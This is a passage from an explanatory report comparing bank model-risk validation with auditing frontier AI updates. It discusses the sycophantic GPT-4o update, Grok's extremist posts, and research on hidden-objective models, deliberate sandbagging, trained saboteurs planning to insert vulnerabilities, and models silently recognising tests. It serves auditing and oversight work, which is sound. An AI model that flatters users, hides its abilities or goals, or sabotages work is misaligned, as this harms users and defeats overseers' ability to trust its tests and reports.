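Some of the expert testers, however, reported after talking to the model that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried mainly about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

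OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of this had led to a test that a new version had to pass before release. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

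OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because of the positive signals from people who had tried it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's two posts do not name the decision-maker or say whether the testers could have delayed the release. At JPMorgan, the Model Review Group could have refused its approval. OpenAI's testers seem to have had an advisory role, and a decision-maker who has good numbers can easily set advice aside.

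### What the tests missed

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Memory also contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

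A small invented example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a lab scores answers out of 10 on two signals:

| | Main signal | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 6 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 |

At first the main signal counts for 75% of the reward and user feedback for 25%. The honest answer earns 7.5 and the flattering one 6.75, so training favors honesty. Suppose engineers then test two changes, each of which lowers the main signal's share by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins, by 7.3 to 7.05. With both, the main signal's share falls to 55% and the flattering answer wins by 7.35 to 7.1, a problem that testing each change separately would have missed.

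OpenAI tested the combined model, but its A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training. Flattery that earned a thumbs-up would have counted as a success in both training and the test.

The fault may also have been missed because its effects took time to appear. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys praise for a business plan on Monday may regret it after spending money on the plan, but a rating given that day would not reflect the later regret.

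### How OpenAI found the fault

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery, and some of the answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a Bloomberg report that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

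By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI began to withdraw its update four days after releasing it, while JPMorgan used its faulty model for more than three months. OpenAI acted sooner partly because it was watching the new version closely in those first days, but also because the fault was much easier to see. Any ChatGPT user could notice the flattery and post an example online, whereas only a few people at JPMorgan ever saw the spreadsheets. A subtler fault in GPT-4o, such as slightly worse advice on rare illnesses, might have lasted as long as the bank's did.

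### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first post promised better training methods, more user testing before release and more choice over ChatGPT's personality. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that post "relatively thin" but compared the second post, published on May 2, to a good report on a service outage.

The second post made more specific commitments. OpenAI was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be small, but it would now announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

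OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only testers' judgment or indirect measurements and the A/B tests looked good. Testers who can block a release might catch new faults that a test for sycophancy would miss. But the promise will be hard to keep for the same reason that OpenAI launched the update. Testers will often have only a feeling that something is wrong, despite favorable test results, and they will sometimes be mistaken.

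### How far the comparison goes

The CIO gained directly from a lower VaR, because it ended the breach and let the traders take more risk. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a model that people liked, but nothing in its posts suggests that anyone there wanted sycophancy. The company relied on measures that missed the fault. Since OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of its decision, an auditor should treat this explanation with a little caution.

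An independent validator who did the usual checks properly would probably have stopped JPMorgan's model, because running it beside the old one for a few weeks would have led them to ask why the new figures were so low. A validator who repeated OpenAI's own tests would have got the same good results. To catch the fault, someone had to test for something those tests left out or investigate why the testers were uneasy.

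| | JPMorgan, January 2012 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks done | Review by a separate group; limited backtesting | Fixed test questions; safety tests; hands-on testing; A/B test |
| Checks skipped or missing | Comparison with the old model; follow-up on the reviewers' conditions; a lower limit to match the new model | A release test for sycophancy; instructions to testers to look for it |
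| Warnings overruled | The breached VaR limits; the reviewers' own concerns about the spreadsheets | Some expert testers' sense that the model was off |

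## Listing what is in use and deciding which changes need review

JPMorgan's reviewers and OpenAI's testers knew they had an update to check. A change can also reach users without any review, either because nobody has listed the thing that changed or because someone has decided the change is too small to matter. Banks guard against the first problem with an inventory of their models, and against the second with rules for deciding which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new review before use.

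### The model inventory

A model inventory lists a bank's models along with the facts people need to manage them. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), Britain's PRA asks banks to include models that are in use, under development or retired. The inventory should also help a bank see how its models depend on one another. If a bank changes its house-price forecast, for example, staff should be able to look up which mortgage models use it.

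Each model usually has a named owner, and the bank puts it in a tier that determines how thoroughly and how often validators check it. Banks must also record when they last validated each model and when the next validation is due, according to Lagan in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article from the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

Errors in a model inventory can do more harm than they appear to, because people rely on it to decide what to check. The slides for the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe banks whose inventories contradicted their own policies. For instance, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the inventory listed some as low. Those models could then get a lighter review than the policy required.

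### An entry for a frontier model

GPT-4o's updates showed that a product name does not identify a version. An inventory entry for a frontier model must list every part that can change its behavior, in enough detail for an auditor to reassemble the version and test it. The table shows a possible entry for the invented assistant whose lab trained it to write shorter answers.

| Field | Example entry |
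|---|---|
| Weights | Build 12, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Reward model | Version 7, any other graders, and how much each counted in training |
| System prompt | The full text, the time of the last edit and who approved it |
| Filters | Version and strictness of the input and output filters |
| Routing and serving | Which requests go to which model and servers; software and compiler versions |
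| Tools | Web search and memory on; payments off |
| Permitted uses | General help for adults; no medical decisions without a clinician |
| Owner | One named manager |
| Last full review | March 3, build 9; English text only |
| Tests | The questions, graders and pass marks used in that review |

(A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.)

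One reward model may help train several assistants, so if reviewers find that version 7 gives high scores to short wrong answers, the lab needs to know which of its models were trained with that version. The scope of the last review matters as much as its date. In the example, the reviewers tested only English text, so nobody has yet reviewed the assistant's answers in Spanish or its voice mode.

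"Permitted uses" is the hardest field to fill in for a general-purpose model. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may record what an AI system is not designed to do and who may start it. A lab could partly fill in the field by recording the same facts for each of its own products, though not for everything its customers build.

The number of versions can grow quickly. Three sets of weights, four system prompts, three filter settings and two kinds of server make 72 possible combinations. No lab could fully review them all, but it could record which ones are live and how many users get each. Software can produce most of that record, because a lab's server settings already specify which parts to load. People would still have to supply the owner, the permitted uses and the scope of the last review.

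### How the EU sorts changes to bank models

With supervisors' permission, banks in the European Union can use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets for credit. Because a lower total requires less capital, they have a reason to prefer model changes that reduce it, as JPMorgan's CIO did. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a bank must put each change to such a model in one of three classes:

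- **Approval:** the bank needs its supervisor's permission before making a material change.
- **Prior notice:** the bank must tell its supervisor at least two months before making certain other changes.
- **Later notice:** the bank can report everything else afterwards, at least once a year.

The regulation lists types of change that always need approval. Any other change needs approval if it cuts the risk-weighted assets the model covers by at least 15%, or the whole banking group's risk-weighted assets for credit by at least 1.5%. A cut of at least 5% in the risk-weighted assets the model covers requires prior notice.

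Suppose a bank has €200 billion of these assets, of which its main mortgage model covers €40 billion. A change that cuts the mortgage total by €3 billion needs approval because it reduces the bank's total by 1.5%, even though it reduces the model's own total by only 7.5%. A small model covering €2 billion would reach the 15% threshold with a cut of €300 million, which is only 0.15% of the bank's total. A change therefore needs approval if it is large relative to either the model or the bank.

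The bank must run the old and new models on the same loans at the same date, so that growth in lending can't hide the effect of the change. It must not split a material change into smaller ones, and if it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the strictest class that might apply.

These thresholds count only decreases, so a faulty change that doubled a model's risk-weighted assets would cross none of them. The European Commission's newer *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025), which covers models of trading risk, counts changes in both directions. An increase of 15% or a decrease of 10% in the combined risk figure generally makes a change material. Banks measure the effect over 15 consecutive business days and use the largest change, because their trading positions vary from day to day. The capital rules for which banks use these models are due to apply from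 January 1, 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

A lab should also review both gains and drops in test scores, because a model that suddenly does better on a safety test may have learned to recognize the test.

### What supervisors learned from ten years of sorting

In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). The draft describes a system with too many material changes. Supervisors spent so much time on banks' requests that they had less time to investigate problems they had found themselves, and banks waited a long time to put improvements into use. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the draft as of early December 2026.

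The EBA kept the numerical thresholds and a shorter list of changes that always need approval. It kept the list because, under the thresholds alone, about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would no longer have been classed as material. It also noted that the effects of a fundamental change may only appear at another stage of the business cycle. A new mortgage model could give almost the same results as the old one in good years and very different ones in a recession.

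Under the draft, a bank that replaces a simple regression with a neural network would still need approval, regardless of the effect on its capital. A lab could keep a similar list, which might include a new pretrained model, a new source of reward in training, and access to a new tool, such as one for making payments. A numerical threshold would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but a rule requiring full review of every new source of reward would have applied, because the update added a reward based on users' ratings.

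The EBA also considered lowering the thresholds but expected that this would produce mostly false alarms. A lab that sent every update to full review could have the same problem. Reviewers who see fifty harmless updates in a row are likely to read the next one less carefully.

Another part of the draft would suit labs almost unchanged. A bank must tell its supervisor before it makes its validation more lenient, by removing a test or lowering a pass mark, but can report a change that makes validation stricter afterwards. The EBA also wants a bank's validators to check how the bank classifies each change, so that the people who want the change don't decide alone how much scrutiny it gets.

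The 2014 regulation requires banks applying for approval to record the model's current and previous version numbers. The draft is weaker in this one respect, because the EBA's new list of documents omits them.

### Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption

In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) dealt with a breach of one of its risk limits by changing an assumption in a model. SVB held deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, and had put much of the money into long-term securities that would lose value if interest rates rose.

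Deposits can offset some of that loss. When rates rise, a bank benefits from customers who leave their money in accounts that pay little interest, and it benefits more the longer they stay. The bank has to estimate how long that will be. Bankers express the estimate as the deposits' duration, which is also a rough measure of how much the deposits' value changes when rates move.

Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds with a duration of five years and $90 of deposits. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, the bonds lose about 10% of their value, or $10. If the bank assumes the deposits have a duration of two years, they offset 4% of $90, or $3.60, leaving a loss of $6.40. If it assumes four years, they offset $7.20 and the loss falls to $2.80. A bank with a loss limit of $5 could therefore go from breaching the limit to meeting it without any change in its bonds or deposits.

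SVB had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. In April 2022, the bank changed its assumptions about deposit duration to address the breach. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive" and found that the bank had not managed the actual risk. Over the same period, SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. It also adopted less conservative assumptions in its stress tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, after repeatedly failing those tests from July 2022.

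In November 2022, supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable". On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so most of the money was at risk if customers stayed.

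The new assumption removed a warning almost a year before SVB failed, when the bank still had time to reduce its risk. The Federal Reserve also blamed the failure on SVB's directors, the bank's dependence on one industry, and its own slow supervision.

The EU's thresholds would not have caught this change, because they are based on capital and SVB had changed a model used for an internal limit. A reviewer could still have asked what the bank had learned about its depositors to justify the new estimate, and whether it had learned this before or after the breach.

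A lab can do something very similar with a test. Suppose it allows an error rate of at most 3% on medical questions and a new version scores 5%. Staff look at the failures, decide that the automatic grader was too strict and replace it. The new version now scores 2% and passes. The staff may be right about the grader, but an auditor should run both graders on both versions:

| | Old grader | New grader |
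|---|---|---|
| Last reviewed version | 2% | 0.5% |
| New version | 5% | 2% |

The lab has changed how it counts errors. With the new grader, the new version passes but makes four times as many errors as the old one, so the model has also become worse.

### Small changes that add up

A bank can classify each change correctly and still have a model that nobody has properly reviewed. In its 2023 policy statement, the PRA asked banks to manage the risk that small recalibrations could add up to a material change "without it being tested". SS1/23 therefore calls for testing when the cumulative change becomes material, as well as after any single material change. In its 2025 slides, the PRA also recommended tracking non-material changes.

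The EU's rule against splitting changes only partly addresses small changes that add up to a large one. The EBA draft would treat changes of the same kind, or changes made at the same time, as one change, but it does not clearly cover unrelated changes made months apart. If a bank made six such changes and each cut a model's risk-weighted assets by 4%, every one would fall below the 5% threshold for prior notice, but together they would cut the total by almost 22%.

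The same can happen with a frontier model. Suppose a lab requires a full review when an update raises the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. The last full review found an error rate of 3%, and each of the next six updates adds 0.4 points.

| Update | Error rate | Rise since previous version | Rise since last full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
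| 3 | 4.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If the lab compares each update with the version just before it, none of the six updates triggers a review, even though the error rate rises by 2.4 points in total. If it instead compares each update with the last fully reviewed version, the third update triggers a review.

Comparing each new version with the last reviewed one also makes a decline easier to see. If testers gave each version 1,000 different questions, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.4 points, but rarely one of 2.4. To make the comparison, the lab has to keep the reviewed version in working order and use the same questions and grader each time.

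The lab also needs a fixed ceiling on the error rate. If reviewers approve the third update, its error rate of 4.2% becomes the new point of comparison, and the next review comes when the rate reaches 5.4%. Reviewers could approve that version too, because the rate has risen only 1.2 points since their last review. A rule that no version may exceed 4.5% would limit the total rise, regardless of how many reviews the lab had held.

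### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later xAI apologized and traced the posts to a change in code that ran before the model received a request. The company said the change had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

The change had restored old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok tended to echo them. The instructions were live for about 16 hours.

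xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and it started to publish its prompts. It did not explain in July whether anyone had reviewed the new code. Engineers may have thought of it as a software change that left the prompt alone.

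A lab can guard against this by recording the complete text that reaches the model, including whatever the surrounding code adds. Before each release, a program can compare that text with the reviewed text and alert someone to any difference. A reviewer would still have to judge whether the new lines mattered, and a few lines about tone could easily look harmless. A short test with hostile posts would have been more informative than reading the new lines.

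### When AI rules require a new assessment

The labs' safety frameworks also have triggers for reassessing a model, but they mostly concern capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. One test was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both the comparison with the last fully assessed model and the time limit on small changes would be familiar to the PRA.

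OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and changes in how people can use an existing model if those changes make the earlier assessment out of date. The word "unexpectedly" is a weakness, because OpenAI has to test an update before it can know whether the gain was larger than expected. Labs revise these frameworks fairly often, so an auditor should note which edition applied on the release date.

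The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A lab that signs the safety chapter agrees to update its report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools and new ways of using the model can all invalidate that case. If the cause is a deliberate change by the lab, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

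California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. The EBA's draft similarly lets banks set some thresholds themselves, but a European bank must also send its supervisor the reasons for each classification.

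Neither the GPT-4o update nor the Grok change would clearly have met any of these triggers, because flattery and hateful posts did not make the models better at helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The frameworks may serve their purpose well, but a lab that reviewed only the updates they cover would miss most of the ordinary harm an update can do.

### What can replace the capital figure

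EU bank thresholds rely on a figure in euros, so a supervisor can compare changes to a mortgage model and a company loan model. Labs have no such figure. It would be safer for them to set a separate threshold for each serious kind of error, such as dangerous medical advice or help with crime, than to combine their test results into a single score, where an improvement in programming might hide worse medical advice. An update that crossed any of these thresholds would require a review.

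Even a separate error rate can hide many changes if they offset each other. The EBA's measure for changes to a bank's definition of default avoids this. The bank counts every borrower whose status changes, in either direction, and divides by the number of defaults before the change, so borrowers entering default can't cancel out those leaving it.

A lab could do the same with a fixed set of 10,000 questions. Suppose the last reviewed version got 300 wrong. The new version corrects 150 of those answers but gets 160 wrong that were previously right. The error rate rises only from 3% to 3.1%, but 310 answers have changed between right and wrong, which is 103% of the original number of errors. More than half of the new version's errors did not occur in the last reviewed version.

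Some of those differences would be random, because a frontier model can answer the same question differently each time. The lab should run the reviewed version twice and calculate the same ratio for those two runs. If the result is 40%, a ratio of 103% for the updated model suggests a real change, while 45% probably does not.

A lab could test its thresholds the way the EBA tested its new criteria, though the EU's percentages themselves are no guide because supervisors chose them for capital. The EBA took a sample of reviews from 2022 to 2024 and checked which changes the new criteria would have caught. A lab could apply its proposed thresholds to old updates, including any it had to withdraw, and count how many bad updates they would have flagged and how many false alarms they would have raised. With only a few known bad updates, it should expect to revise the thresholds later.

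Two months' notice would be far too long for most of a lab's changes, and harmful for some. OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, for example, was itself an update that a notice period would have delayed. Under the European Commission's trading-risk rules, a bank that has fallen short of a particular requirement can skip the usual four weeks' notice if it promptly tells its supervisor before making the fix. Similarly, a lab could let engineers make urgent repairs immediately, provided they log each one and someone independent reviews it within a few days.

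## Judging whether the design is sound

A full review usually starts with the model's design. No set of tests can cover every case in which a model will be used, so a validator also uses the conceptual soundness review to look for reasons to expect the model to work in untested cases.

### How a validator reviews a bank model

A validator reviewing the earlier example, a model that predicts how many mortgage borrowers will default within two years, first asks what the bank will use it for. The Federal Reserve writes in its 2026 guidance that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, method and tests.

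The validator then examines the theory behind the model. Economists have a reasonable account of why people default on mortgages: they lose their income, or they owe more than the house is worth. The model should therefore predict more defaults when unemployment rises. If it predicts fewer, the validator knows something is wrong without waiting two years for the outcomes.

The developers will also have made assumptions, perhaps that borrowers will repay early as often as they did in the past decade. The validator lists these and changes them one at a time to see which matter most.

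Data problems can be harder to spot. Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. But the PRA warned banks in 2025 that this may not reveal a problem with the whole sample, because the held-back part has the same gaps. A model built only on data from salaried borrowers could pass this test and still fail on the self-employed.

Finally, the validator reads the developmental evidence, which is the record of what the developers tried and how they tested it. This should include the methods they rejected, because the validator can't tell from the winning model alone how many candidates it was chosen from. Luck probably explains part of its score if it was the best of three hundred, but probably not if it was the best of three.

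For models with little theory to check, the 2026 guidance says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Interpretability means explaining why a model produces the output it does. The guidance also says that banks that buy a model without receiving its code, data or method should still try to understand its design and the data behind it. An outsider who audits a lab is in roughly the same position as these banks.

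### UBS and the AAA rating

UBS, a Swiss bank, lost billions of dollars in 2007 on mortgage securities that rating agencies had rated AAA, their top grade. By April 2008 its write-downs over nine months had reached $37.4 billion, the most any bank had reported, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

Many of the losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The arranger of a CDO pools many bonds, in this case largely backed by US mortgages, and sells claims on the pool that are ranked by priority. Losses fall first on holders of the lowest-ranked claims and reach holders of the "super senior" claims only if they are very large.

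One desk, which had 35 to 40 people at its peak, was responsible for about $12 billion of UBS's write-downs in 2007. According to the press account *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, the bank trusted the AAA ratings so much that it hedged only 2–4% of many super-senior holdings. The ratings also led it to treat CDOs more leniently in its value at risk (VaR) calculations.

A rating is partly the output of a model, and UBS relied on ratings without adequately testing the model's assumptions. The most important assumption was how likely the bonds were to fail together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal bonds, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and the senior claim loses money only if more than 30 of them do. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of a loss on the senior claim is less than one in 10 million.

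Now suppose the chance of a housing crash is 1 in 20, and each bond has an 8% chance of failing in normal times and a 50% chance in a crash. The average chance of failure is still about 10%, but the senior claim now has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing money. Someone with data only from normal times would see no losses on the senior claim in either case. Any VaR model that uses a year or two of recent prices has the same weakness.

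The other main source of UBS's write-downs was the asset-backed securities in its liquidity reserve, the assets a bank keeps so that it can raise cash quickly. UBS had set up this portfolio in late 2002 or early 2003, after its own credit staff downgraded Japan and it had to cut its Japanese holdings, according to the blog post *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*. A credit rating estimates the risk of default, but not how easily a bank could sell the security to raise cash in a crisis.

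UBS also had evidence from its own analysts, who were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its trading teams asked for higher risk limits, as Risk.net reported in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

These findings come from UBS's own investigation. Its general counsel and internal auditors prepared the report for the regulator with help from outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission confirmed the causes, but its *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) notes that UBS had apparently not assessed how much each one contributed. We therefore don't know how much of the loss a better review of the ratings would have prevented.

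When a lab uses one model's scores as evidence that another model's answers are safe, it is relying on something like a rating. An auditor should ask what the scoring model assumes and what conditions could make many of its scores wrong at once.

### What an auditor of a frontier model can review

Several labs publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which can serve as statements of purpose. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. By February 2025, the Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that added a reward for users' thumbs-up ratings. Before anyone trained or tested the model, a reviewer could have compared the new reward with the Model Spec and asked whether flattery would earn a thumbs-up.

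These documents are less exact than a bank's statement of purpose because they set out many aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and leave the model to weigh them. A reviewer can find a reward that plainly contradicts the document, but it is harder to show that a reward gives each aim the right weight.

An auditor should also ask for training data records that show where each dataset came from, which model or people wrote it, what instructions the raters had, what the lab filtered out, and what has changed since the last reviewed version. The PRA's warning about unrepresentative samples applies here too. If the raters compared answers only in English, a test on comparisons held out from training would not measure performance in Spanish.

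Even complete records can leave out something important. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. They told a model to do this, let it reason privately, deleted the instructions and the reasoning, and trained on what was left. When asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the resulting models wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read the training examples would have found some bad work but might well have missed the plan.

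The most useful document may be one that links each intended behavior to the part of training meant to produce it. For the invented assistant that learns to give shorter answers, it might look like this:

| Intended behavior | What training rewards | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers that keep important warnings | Shorter answers, when raters judge both to be right | Would a rater notice a missing warning? |
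| Programs that work | Passing a set of tests | Could a program pass by storing the expected answers? |
| Correcting users who are wrong | Nothing specific | Why does the lab expect this behavior? |

A reviewer can complete this table without running the model. The last row is probably the most valuable, because a gap in training is easy to overlook when everyone is focused on its contents.

The table can't show how far a learned behavior will spread beyond the training tasks. Treutlein and colleagues trained two of their saboteurs on coding transcripts but not on questions and answers about Anthropic's work, yet both models also gave worse answers to those questions. The sabotage spread somewhat to outside coding tasks with a similar format, and much less to other coding tasks. The researchers learned this by testing the finished models.

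### Explaining a decision from its inputs

Banks often explain machine-learning models by estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two Bank of England staff, tested four popular methods of doing this. They created artificial data with 50 inputs, so they knew exactly how much each one mattered. They fitted four kinds of model, asked each method to rank the inputs by importance, and compared its ranking with the true one. They repeated this 500 times.

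The rankings were almost perfect when the inputs were unrelated, but when the inputs were mildly correlated, typically at about 0.2, the median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

One of the methods, for example, shuffles the values of a single input among borrowers and measures how much worse the predictions get. But shuffling loan amounts and not monthly repayments creates impossible borrowers, such as someone repaying a $500,000 loan at $100 a month. The model's predictions for such borrowers are a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

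The study appeared on a staff blog and does not necessarily represent the Bank's view, but the PRA used it in its 2025 slides to warn banks that these methods are likely to mislead. Explaining a frontier model's answer by ranking the words in the prompt would be risky, because words depend on one another at least as much as facts about a loan do.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest studying how a model's output changes under structured "what if" variations, and a lab could do this easily. For example, a reviewer could change only the user's stated opinion in a question about tax law. If the model's account of the law changed too, the reviewer would have found a fault without needing to explain it.

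### Can auditors find a hidden goal?

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a blind test of auditors. They trained a model to do whatever it believed flawed reward models scored highly, and to hide that motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Four teams who knew nothing about the training had to find the single motive behind these habits.

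The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is a good argument for giving auditors more access, though four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a later test of AI agents on the same problem. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and looking inside the model were the most important. The researchers had developed the agents on this problem, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

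Auditors did badly when another team was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were built to score below their full ability on certain tests. A second team spent up to 160 hours studying all five and classified only one correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

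The second team then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both bad models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. An auditor allowed to train a model may therefore be able to measure what it can do without knowing whether it was hiding anything.

The auditors in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise had an easier task, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One researcher working with an automated agent correctly sorted three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores showed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared in the averages over about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst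 scores, which an auditor who received only a lab's summary could not have done.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a frontier model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers try to infer from them what the model is representing, including things that do not appear in its output.

So far this has helped auditors less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. That tool required no access to activations.

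Tools that used activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made it slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Some tools produced so much noise that the agent followed false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

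Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. But the description may still be false as a reader would understand it, because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy.

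*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden goal in Anthropic's test 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, four to five times the rate for the alternatives. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This affects how far an auditor can trust the model's test results.

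A similar tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that existing versions gave vague and sometimes made-up answers. The paper's improvements made the tool more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

An auditor can use a tool like this to find a fault and then confirm it by other means, but using one to clear a model is much harder. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about demonstrating misalignment this way but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). A bank validator can be reassured by finding that a credit model responds sensibly to income, whereas an auditor who finds no sign of deception in a frontier model may have looked in the wrong place.

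The labs' own interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

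Some researchers are less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that people can already understand most neurons even in very large models. Even if this is right, an auditor would still have to use an account of individual neurons to judge how the whole model will behave.

Banks are also taking an interest. In an October 2026 Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discussed their method for monitoring AI through its internal workings.

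### Why there is no theory to check

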